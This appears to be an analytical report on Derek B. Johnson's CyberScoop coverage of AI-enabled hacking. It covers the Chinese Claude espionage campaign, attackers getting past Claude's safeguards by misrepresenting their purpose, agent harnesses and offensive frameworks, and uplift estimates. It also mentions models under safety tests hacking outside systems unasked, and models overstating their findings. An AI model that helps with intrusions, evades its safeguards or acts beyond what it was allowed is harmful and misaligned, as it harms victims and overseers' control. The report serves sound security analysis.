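# Derek B. Johnson's reporting on AI-enabled hacking

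## The reporter, his sources and the terms of the subject

Derek B. Johnson is a reporter at CyberScoop, a US trade news site on cybersecurity. According to his author page, he covers cybersecurity, elections and the federal government, and has covered security news for various publications since 2017. He was previously a senior staff writer at Federal Computer Week, where he covered government-wide IT policy, and then a senior reporter at SC Media, a security trade publication, according to Roush's undated notice, *CyberScoop News hires Johnson as a reporter*. He freelanced before both jobs. He has a bachelor's degree in print journalism from Hofstra University and a master's in public policy from George Mason University.

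Since November 2025 Johnson has written often about AI-enabled hacking: breaking into computer systems with the help of a large language model (a "model" for short), which is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code and, with suitable software, operate other programs. Usually a criminal or a spy directs the model. In several incidents of 2026 nobody did, and models under test broke into outside systems on their way to solving an exercise. His main pieces are these:

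- About 14 November 2025: *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, on a spying operation that used Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic.
- About 26 November 2025: *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*, on the reaction in the House of Representatives.
- 15 July 2026: *Forget the model*, on the software that companies build around models.
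- About 21 July 2026: *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack*, on an intrusion at a platform for sharing AI code.
- About 4 August 2026: *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*, on further incidents during safety tests.
- 13 August 2026: *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, on cheaper models.
- 17 September 2026: *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, on security professionals who reject doomsday predictions.
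- 2 October 2026: *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, on who could be liable when a model breaks in unasked.
- 24 November 2026: *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, on a British government warning.
- 7 December 2026: *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go*, on one attacker who breached three organisations in five days.

All ten carry Johnson's byline, although the metadata of the Apereo page lists Greg Otto, CyberScoop's editor-in-chief. Otto also writes about the subject for CyberScoop under his own name, as in *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* and *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

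Johnson's stories usually present other people's opinions rather than his own. Editors often write headlines, so the headline about the apocalypse is poor evidence of what he thinks, and in the article he attributes that view to the experts he interviewed. He sometimes draws his own conclusions. In the Apereo story, he called the case "a stark reminder" that freely available models can already support the kind of attack experts worry about, and in November 2025 he inferred from Anthropic's account that Claude had depended on people to check its work.

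### An ordinary intrusion, step by step

Suppose someone sets out to steal an insurer's customer records. Security people use "threat actor" for the person or group behind the attack, whether a teenager or a foreign ministry, and "attack chain" for the steps from studying the insurer to stealing the records.

The attacker first studies the target to learn which of the insurer's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. Much of this is tedious reading and sorting, and a model can do a good deal of it by summarising public material or by running ordinary scanning programs and interpreting the results. The model can also get things wrong. CyberScoop reported that in the Claude campaign it sometimes presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

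The attacker next needs a way into the system. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. For many vulnerabilities, the software's maker has already issued a fix that the victim has not installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maker does not yet know about it. Models can look for flaws by reading code or probing a running system, and can help turn a flaw into an exploit. Google, in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), named exploits as the most common way into the systems in the intrusions it observes, so help at this stage matters more than it would if most attackers got in another way. Models can also write the messages used in phishing, the main alternative, in which the attacker tricks an employee into handing over a password.

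An attacker who breaks into a network rarely starts on the machine that holds the records. They have to move through the network, collecting passwords and looking for an account with wider powers, and each discovery changes what to try next. An attacker using a chatbot must carry out each suggestion and report the result before getting another. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps itself, using software tools and reacting to what they return. It can try a password, read the error and try something else while the attacker is away.

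Finally, the attacker copies the data out or does damage, for example by encrypting files and demanding a ransom. A model can sort the stolen data much faster than a person can, and may find material in it for the next attack.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, context and memory and determines when a human must step in. An offensive framework is packaged software for automating attacks, usually intended for authorised security testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems. ARTEX is the framework mentioned most often in the coverage from late 2026.

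A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Customers normally use it through the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor them. An open-weight model, which Johnson and his sources often call "open-source", is one that anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor its use. This difference affects both the attacks and the evidence about them.

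### Who saw what

Security companies, government agencies and AI laboratories publish threat reports, which describe attacks they have seen. A laboratory may publish one when it finds spies or criminals among its users. Johnson's first stories drew on Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the company's Threat Intelligence team. Only such a team can see what the attackers typed, how they got round the model's safeguards, and what the model did in reply and when. Jacob Klein, who leads the team, could tell Johnson that the attackers mostly worked office hours and took weekends off.

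The laboratory cannot see what the attackers did with other tools on their own machines, and if they switch to an open-weight model, it can no longer see any of their activity. It also usually lacks the victims' records, which matters because when a model exaggerates its findings, the exaggerations appear in the laboratory's logs too.

An AI laboratory can be both embarrassed and helped by a story like this. It is embarrassing that its model helped a spy, but an account in which the model did the work of skilled hackers also advertises the model. Anthropic went on to argue, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, that the abilities attackers had used also make Claude crucial for defence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the company's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic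 had shared them privately with firms and research laboratories. Perhaps that was enough for the defenders who received them, but others had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Security companies, by contrast, work from evidence on the victim's computers. After the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, for example, the victim could describe what the intruder had done but could not tell which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. For the Apereo story, CrowdStrike, a large US security company, gave CyberScoop exclusive research that reconstructed the attacks almost minute by minute. CrowdStrike's analysts inferred that a person was steering the attacks because bursts of machine-speed activity alternated with short pauses, after which the attacks improved. They identified the model, with only moderate confidence, as a customised version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM. Some traces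 suggested a Turkish speaker, but the analysts made no formal attribution.

Other companies run experiments. For the July 2026 story on harnesses, Cato Networks, which sells network security, gave CyberScoop exclusive results from a test in which an agent built on OpenAI's models attacked simulated networks. A test has the advantage of known starting conditions. Cato's researchers supplied an attack machine, the target's public address and a set of low-level login details of the kind phishing yields, but withheld the layout of the network and any route through it. The test therefore provides evidence about what an agent can do after somebody has obtained a password, but little about obtaining one.

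These companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Cato had joined an OpenAI partner programme in June 2026 (Cato Networks, *Cato Advances Enterprise Defense, Joining the OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*, 2026), and within three weeks of Johnson's story it launched a product against AI-assisted attacks (Lagonsin, *Cato launches AI threat prevention for cyber attacks*, 2026). The findings may still be sound. Exclusivity is a smaller problem, because rival researchers have had no chance to scrutinise the work when the story appears. In the Apereo article, Johnson quotes only Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike.

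Government agencies hear from many victims, so they can make broader claims than a vendor can from its own customers. In November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. But they gave no count in the statements that Johnson reported, and an increase in reports can partly mean that more organisations have learned to recognise such attacks. A week later, Otto described similar alerts from the US, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. These alerts add some support, but less than independent observations would, because such agencies share information and read each other's warnings. Officials are not selling a product, but they do want organisations to install updates, and the message that good practice stops nearly everything suits that purpose.

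The remaining sources are hearings and interviews. On 17 December 2025, two House subcommittees questioned Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, along with witnesses from Google and elsewhere. Such questioning can bring out details a company had no reason to dwell on. CyberScoop reported that lawmakers asked Graham why Anthropic had taken two weeks to identify the attackers. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), also includes written follow-up questions to four witnesses. But IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* shows that the members were working largely from Anthropic's report, and they put their questions about it to Anthropic's own witness, so the hearing helps explain the report but does not confirm it.

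Witnesses must declare some of their interests. The form Graham (2025) filed covers federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, over the previous thirty-six months. His more obvious interest is that his employer sells Claude.

The people Johnson interviews are often former officials, lawyers or security company executives, and some fit two of these descriptions. Matt Hartman, for example, had been a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA and was chief strategy officer at Merlin Group, a private firm, when he told Johnson in September 2026 that companies can do a good deal to control harmful AI behaviour. Interviewees like Hartman know from experience how attacks and institutions work, but they seldom have the logs of the incident under discussion.

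### Uplift, and three questions for any report

Uplift is what AI adds to an attacker's ability beyond what the same attacker could do with ordinary tools. Measuring it requires comparing whether an attack succeeds, how long it takes and how many people it needs with and without the model, keeping the attacker and target the same. Even a perfect record of a real attack would not be enough to measure uplift, because nobody carried out the same attack without AI. The case without the model still includes a lot of automation, since hackers had programs for scanning networks and guessing passwords long before language models existed. Comparing an AI agent with a person typing commands by hand would therefore overstate uplift.

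Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, complained that outsiders could not tell which tasks in the Claude campaign AI had really accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Johnson's story comes closest to an answer with Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This is a useful claim about uplift, but Klein was estimating the labour saved after seeing only the work done with AI, and had to imagine how it would have been done without it.

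Uplift also varies with the attacker. AI may make an attack possible for a beginner who could not otherwise have broken in, while it mostly saves an expert time, which can go into attacking more organisations. Meyers told Johnson that he was more concerned about the skilled operator guiding an agent. Experiments could in principle measure these differences, but the vendor tests in Johnson's stories mainly make other comparisons. XBOW, a company that builds AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, compared models with one another, and Cato was interested in what its harness contributed. Neither account includes a human team attacking the same targets with ordinary tools.

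Even without that comparison, a reader can ask how much of an attack was automated, whether the methods were new, and whether ordinary defences would have worked.

Any figure for automation depends on what is counted. An agent can send thousands of trivial requests in an hour, so counting actions makes the human's share of the work look tiny, while counting important decisions may make it look large. In the Claude campaign, people built the framework that ran the operation, which Klein called the hardest part, and Anthropic's diagram showed at least four points at which a person checked the output. The automated share also doesn't measure uplift. An agent may do nine-tenths of a job and add little, because an old scanning program could have done the same work, or it may do only one step and make the attack possible, because the attacker couldn't have done that step without it.

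Novelty matters because defenders have no fix for an unknown flaw and may have no way of detecting an unknown technique. Most of Johnson's sources on real attacks report few new flaws or techniques. Meyers said that AI is largely "just doing what we already know", and the NCSC officials wrote that none of the vulnerabilities or attacks they had seen was novel. That is reassuring about the methods, but a familiar attack that takes an hour can still succeed against a company that takes a month to install an update.

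Whether ordinary defences are enough depends on whether that means the defences victims had or the ones they should have had. The NCSC officials judged that good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen, but many organisations run old systems that nobody has maintained for years. The type of defence also matters. CrowdStrike found that detection based on known indicators of compromise was largely ineffective in the Apereo attacks because the intruder used programs already on the victims' machines. Meyers nevertheless thought that organisations could stop such attacks if they kept their systems in good order and could see what was happening across their entire networks.

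## Attackers' use of commercial AI models

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. Its Threat Intelligence team had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Johnson's article appeared a day after the announcement.

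Johnson incorrectly wrote in CyberScoop that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic reported about 30 targets and only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Most of the attacks failed, or at least Anthropic could not confirm that they had worked. In December, Johnson wrote that the campaign had "targeted" more than 30 entities, which is close to Anthropic's account.

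### How the hackers and Claude divided the work

To prepare, the human attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its model write and run software, and connected it to ordinary open-source security programs such as network scanners and password crackers. They also chose the targets and got past the model's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Klein told Johnson that once the framework existed, an operator would enter a target and "click a button".

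Claude then studied the target's systems, often working on several targets at once, and listed what it found. A person reviewed the list before Claude continued. Next it looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other machines, but it needed permission to enter the most sensitive systems. It sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy, and a person chose what to keep. Claude also documented each operation, and Anthropic saw signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

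In its shorter summary, Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each attack and called the human involvement sporadic. Johnson looked at the same checkpoints and concluded that Claude relied on people. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the interventions were few and short but came at points where a mistake would have had serious consequences. Claude did make mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work.

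### Testing the numbers

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but accounts differ on what that work includes. The full report applies the figure to "tactical work", which excludes choosing targets and building the framework. The shorter summary applies it to the campaign, and Johnson's December article applies it to the attack chain. The full report's wording is the safest, because people chose the targets and built the framework.

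It is also unclear what Anthropic was counting. Anthropic cited the pace of the activity and the volume of requests, and counting requests favours the machine. Its two worked examples give hours and minutes instead. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a vulnerability while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Matching the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other, the human share of the time comes to about 3 to 5%, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gave for human effort overall. Time is a poor measure of labour here anyway, since Claude could make several requests a second. (Anthropic at first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

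Klein's estimate that the job would have taken about ten people fits the upper end of Anthropic's range. If people still do 10% of the labour, one operator can do the work of ten, and if they do 20%, the work of five. This calculation leaves out the labour of building the framework. Let W be the labour an all-human team would need, h the share that people still do, and F the labour of building the framework. The hackers' productivity rises by a factor of W / (F + hW).

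Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would take a human team 100 days of labour and that the framework took 20 days to build. With h at 10%, the hackers spend 10 days on the attack plus the 20 days of building, so the gain is a little over three rather than ten. If they reuse the framework for ten such attacks, they spend 120 days on what would have taken 1,000, and the gain rises to about eight. A framework like this is therefore most useful to someone with many targets, as this group had.

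Anthropic gave no figures for the labour of building the framework or the number of operators. Klein spoke of "the human operator", but the full report describes operators handing work over to one another. The number matters because replacing ten people with three is much less impressive than replacing them with one.

### The dispute over the report

Besides complaining about the missing indicators of compromise, Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Anthropic agreed about the tools, writing that the hackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source ones and used little custom malware. But it found this worrying, because if ordinary tools and a model are enough, many other groups can do the same.

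I think Beaumont gave defenders the right advice and Anthropic correctly predicted what attackers would do next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic was judging its own forecast, but it described cases involving criminals and a lone political activist as well as spies.

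Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately, but this did not address the other gaps. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools. Easterly credited the company for disclosing the attacks, but wanted to know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had intervened and how reliable its output was. Anthropic reported four to six human decisions per attack, which partly answers her second question, but it published no error rate, so readers cannot tell how often Claude's findings were false. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, took the more cynical view that the company was boasting.

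Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that Chinese state hackers had used an American model. They had private models available, and Anthropic was likely to catch them. She suggested to Johnson that "they did want to be seen", so that the US government would know China could do what everyone feared.

Later evidence makes this conjecture less likely, because other governments' hackers use American models too. In February 2026, Johnson reported in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle* that North Korean and Iranian groups had been using Google's Gemini for research and technical help. In September, Anthropic described a spying operation aligned with Russia that ran largely on Claude. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, had already offered a simpler explanation for the Chinese campaign. It argued that speed and scale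 are useful to attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden. The Chinese hackers may have used Claude simply because it was the best tool they could get.

### The House hearing and the limits of late 2025

CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Johnson's December article, covers a congressional hearing on 17 December. Graham said there that "the proof of concept is there" and that attackers shut out of American models would find the technology elsewhere. He asked for faster safety testing by companies and government, and for a ban on selling high-performance chips to China. The chip ban would not have stopped this campaign, since the hackers were using a model on Anthropic's own service, but it is aimed at the models they might build or run instead. Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, said that defenders also had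 to use AI, to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers reached them. Axios reported that the witnesses also wanted better ways to share threat information with the government, and that Graham wanted companies to be able to warn one another.

Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, was incredulous at how easily the hackers had got round Claude's safeguards. He said a request to look for vulnerabilities should surely be flagged immediately. Legitimate security testers routinely make such requests, so most of the flags would be for them. But Magaziner was asking for a review, not an automatic refusal, and his question exposed a real weakness. Anthropic officials had told CyberScoop that they relied mostly on monitoring users' behaviour from outside the model. Suspicious behaviour can take time to form a pattern, and in this case the attackers had time to get into several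 networks.

Other people in the article doubted that the tools were as good as the hearing suggested. Andy Piazza, director of threat intelligence at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, agreed that AI reduced the technical skill attackers needed but had not seen it produce new kinds of attack. He said models tended to write malware based on exploits already on the internet, so ordinary monitoring tools could easily detect it.

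Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, said that a single agent usually could not manage a complex attack because it had to make so many requests that it eventually lost track of the task. When several agents were used, they locked one another out or undid one another's work. Models were good at studying networks and at correcting course when a person gave them feedback, he said, but some tasks needed a lot of external structure. Models also overstated their findings, and Ziegler compared asking one for an exploit to sending out an eager dog that may bring back a clump of leaves and insist it is the ball.

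XBOW sells a system that supplies this kind of structure, so Ziegler's account suits its business. The account is also consistent with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic reported that Claude kept its place in operations lasting several days, but the hackers' framework supplied the memory the model lacked by storing the progress of each attack and combining the results.

Several of these late-2025 limits did not last. In May 2026, Google reported for the first time that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and develop an exploit for it (Claims Journal, *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations*, 2026). They planned to use the exploit on a large scale but did not do so. In September, Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) described Chinese-speaking operators, including undergraduates,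 whose lead agent divided work among other agents and kept its memory between sessions. They found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The Russian-aligned operation used agents to rework its malware whenever a security product recognised it, which also weakened Piazza's reassurance about detection.

### Extortion, fraud and phishing

The espionage campaign was the most automated misuse Anthropic had seen, but most criminals were using models for simpler things. Klein told Johnson that in March 2025 they were copying text from chatbot conversations to make malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts and other code faster. Later that year, Claude directly helped carry out attacks.

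Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as ransomware gangs do. He or she used Claude at nearly every step, including to read the stolen financial records and work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, though Anthropic did not report that anyone had paid.

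In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions in this case. In November, to show how much further the Chinese group had gone, it wrote that people in the earlier operation had been "very much still in the loop". Both statements may be true, but they show how loosely an AI lab can describe a model's autonomy.

The August report also covered North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, with the wages going to the regime. Claude helped them invent careers and prepare for interviews, and about 80% of their use looked like the daily work of someone already employed. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, but Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without help. If so, this is the strongest kind of uplift, because they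 could not have carried out the fraud without the model. But Anthropic saw only what they asked Claude, and people do not ask for help with things they can already do. The same weakness affects its account of a British-based ransomware seller, who charged $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the software alone.

Johnson wrote about OpenAI's equivalent report, which mostly concerned scams and propaganda, in CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* (25 February 2026). In one romance scam run from Cambodia, human and AI operators both wrote to victims. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that other scammers posed as law firms or US officials. The advantage was often just better English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) noted that scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that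 were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. An OpenAI official said the company knew of no case in which attackers had used ChatGPT for automated hacking, but that several investigations were still open.

Johnson has also covered fraud that uses cloned voices. In May 2025, in CyberScoop's *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials*, he reported that someone was posing as senior officials to get into the personal accounts of other officials. By December, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials*, the FBI had found cases dating back two years earlier than it first thought. The impersonator moves the conversation to an encrypted app, offers something flattering, such as a meeting with the president, and then asks for personal documents, money or access to the victim's contacts, who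 become new victims or people to impersonate.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Johnson that fakery was not new but that AI had made it easier and possible on a large scale. In *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, Johnson's colleague Kapko (2026) later covered three men who allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to wire them money.

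### Malware for a water plant

The hackers Anthropic described had experts to check what Claude gave them. Attackers without such experts can produce malware that doesn't work, as in a case Johnson covered in April 2026 in CyberScoop's *Dragos: Despite AI use, new malware targeting water plants is 'hype'*. The security company Darktrace had found a program called ZionSiphon, whose author apparently wanted to sabotage chlorine levels in Israeli drinking water. Darktrace noticed that the sample did not work because of an error in the part that selected targets.

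Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, thought that fixing this error would make no difference. Its analyst Jimmy Wylie explained in *ZionSiphon* that the program looked for desalination software under invented names and tried to change chlorine settings in files that do not exist, and that a language model had probably guessed both. Making the program work would take months of research on a particular plant, and probably a break-in to collect the details. Wylie withheld the technical evidence to avoid helping the program's author, so outsiders have to take some of his analysis on trust, much as they did with Anthropic's report. His argument is still convincing, because a model can generate code for a plant without accurate information about it, and a user unfamiliar with the plant will not spot the invented details.

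Wylie's larger complaint was that ZionSiphon takes up time that water companies' few security staff could spend on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has repeatedly broken into American infrastructure.

Dragos also investigated an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to study the network, develop tools and move between office computers. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* calls this the first documented AI-assisted attack on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment, and credits the AI with identifying and targeting the controls by itself. The models could test their guesses on a real network, whereas ZionSiphon's author seems to have relied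 on untested ones.

### What the laboratories cannot see

The AI laboratories' reports all draw on people who used a commercial service and got caught. Anthropic based one of its broader studies on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it excludes anyone who escaped notice or ran a model on their own computer. The published case studies are even more selective because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

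In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it was only one part of the world of AI. Google also acknowledged that it had no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own tools. Criminals were already selling such tools to one another in 2025.

A single ChatGPT account revealed the harassment campaign in Johnson's February story and gave OpenAI a glimpse of activity on other models. The account belonged to someone in Chinese law enforcement who used it to edit reports on "cyber special operations". Those reports mentioned Chinese models that the agency was running locally. The user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model had refused. Weeks later, the user's prompts indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with the help of another model.

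## Harnesses, cheaper models and the attacks of 2026

An attacker banned by one AI company can switch to another model if the software around it still works. In July 2026, Johnson argued in CyberScoop that this software, called the harness, was becoming far more important to both attack and defence, while policymakers were still watching the newest models.

A harness works in a loop. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the result with whatever else the model needs for the next step. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness also stores information the agent has gathered and supplies the relevant parts later. The people behind the 2025 Claude campaign had built a framework like this.

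Most of Johnson's interviewees used harnesses for defence. Eric Doerr, chief product officer at the security company Tenable, said his company runs each new model through its harness to see where it does better or worse than the last one. Dan Rapp of Proofpoint, another security company, said frontier models supply "raw reasoning power" but need a good harness and accurate information to perform well. These companies build harnesses and rely on other companies' models, so they have a reason to stress the importance of harnesses.

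### What the Cato test measured

Johnson's main evidence came from Cato Networks, whose researchers connected two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, to Cato's own harness. The agent started with an ordinary employee's login details and had to find out for itself the server type, the operating system version and where the powerful accounts were. Across six scenarios on simulated networks, it completed the whole attack chain and gained an administrator's control of the network. The fastest attack took 40 minutes, and Johnson didn't give a typical time.

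Guy Weisel, one of the researchers, told Johnson that the agent did best when the harness gave it suitable context, and that this supported the view that "it's not just about the frontier model". The article doesn't include the comparison needed to support this conclusion. To measure the harness's contribution, Cato would have to run the same model against the same networks several times with its own harness and several times with a simple one that anyone can get, since a model with no tools would fail. Weisel's remark suggests that the context varied between scenarios, but the scenarios with better context may also have been easier. Cato also had little commercial reason to look for a modest result.

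Evidence from real attackers gives the harness argument better support. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), the head of Google's threat intelligence group told a House subcommittee that attackers had found vulnerabilities by pairing less sophisticated models with purpose-built harnesses. She also described a suspected Chinese group whose agent had a memory system and switched between open-source tools by itself while it studied Asian technology firms.

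But the harness may not have to be very good. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, October 2026) covered CrowdStrike's study of four groups, two with sophisticated harnesses and two with simple ones. The groups with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to a larger campaign was the budget for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and developers charge for.

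### Cheap models, run many times

If tokens are the main constraint, attackers should care a great deal about price. In August, Johnson reported XBOW's tests of how well models could find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a site's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because attackers often can't see the code. XBOW attributed the improvement to the newer model's ability to test a suspected flaw against the running site.

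These figures are good evidence that models improved, but weaker evidence about the cheap models in Johnson's headline. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models in April, and Johnson still called it "near-frontier" in August. For models such as the open-weight GLM-5.2, he reported only that they performed very strongly at many hacking tasks.

Ziegler of XBOW told Johnson that a weaker model can still be the better buy. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model would fail to stay on track during a long task, so giving it more time was pointless. Now a user can run a cheap model repeatedly until it outperforms an expensive one.

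Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheap model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each run. If ten runs are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%.

Runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose instead that there are some systems the model can never break into, making up half of the total, and that it has a 40% chance per run against the others. The average chance per run is still 20%, but ten runs now succeed against only about half of the systems, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. This is a real concern because research from Anthropic, which Johnson covers in the same article, found that agents often behave alike where people would try different things. Each failed run against a live network also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

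The number of runs an attacker can afford depends heavily on the model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy fewer than two runs with GLM but about 71 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek was clearly the weaker of the two Chinese models on that network.

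### Finding flaws and using them

A large budget can also allow many agents to work at once. Anthropic had teams of agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, while agents that shared information found 266. By Johnson's figures, the first team used 6.5 million tokens and the second used 27 million. The separate agents would presumably have found more with 27 million tokens, but at the same rate they would have found only about 87.

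Johnson wrote that few individuals or organisations could afford such research, but his figures don't support this. 27 million tokens would cost about $23 at the price AISI gave for Opus, and only about $230 at ten times that price. Either the token counts cover only part of the experiment or money was not much of an obstacle.

Access was a bigger one. Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models in its test, on general sale. In April 2026 it gave the model to Project Glasswing, a consortium of large technology companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in common products.

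CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* described two responses to the model. The first was a report by three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, and its contributors included Easterly. It predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could install fixes. Attackers could also adopt AI without the caution and bureaucracy of a large company.

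The second response came from AISI, which had tested the model and was more measured. Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CyberScoop reported that in three of ten runs the model completed an average of 24 steps. But AISI later described Mythos as the first model to finish the whole attack, so the article probably confused the number of runs that finished with the average number of steps across all ten, and so understated the result.

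AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also found that models kept making progress as it raised their token budgets to the limit of 100 million, which fits CrowdStrike's view that budgets limit attackers.

XBOW judged Mythos excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that it can be exploited, because an attacker may be unable to reach it from outside or another protection may stop the attack. Doerr made a similar point about defence when he told Johnson that companies have far more potential problems than they can fix and must work out which ones are real. Anthropic's 266 flaws are therefore a poor guide to how many break-ins they would make possible.

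Finding flaws without exploiting them is more useful to defenders, since a software maker can fix a flaw without proving that anyone could use it. But the advantage shrinks once the fix is public, because attackers can then target everyone who has not installed it. Joyce testified that attackers already use AI to strike before people install fixes. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Johnson reported that by November American policymakers were also worrying about outages that widespread patching seemed to have helped cause. Some equipment will never get a fix. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, pointed to routers whose manufacturers had gone out of business long ago.

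### The attacks of autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC described the attacks behind the "marked rise" it reported. The attackers had combined offensive frameworks with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Johnson reported that the frameworks tried, in quick succession, everything a victim had exposed to the internet, and that the results ranged from outages to full compromise.

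Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quoted the NCSC as saying that the tools inside these frameworks offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker, but that the frameworks brought "an uplift in capability". The uplift came from how the frameworks used the tools. The frameworks worked faster than a person, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

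CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying group that used the ARTEX framework with DeepSeek and a commercial model against several high-value targets. The company's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that another attacker stole data from financial institutions.

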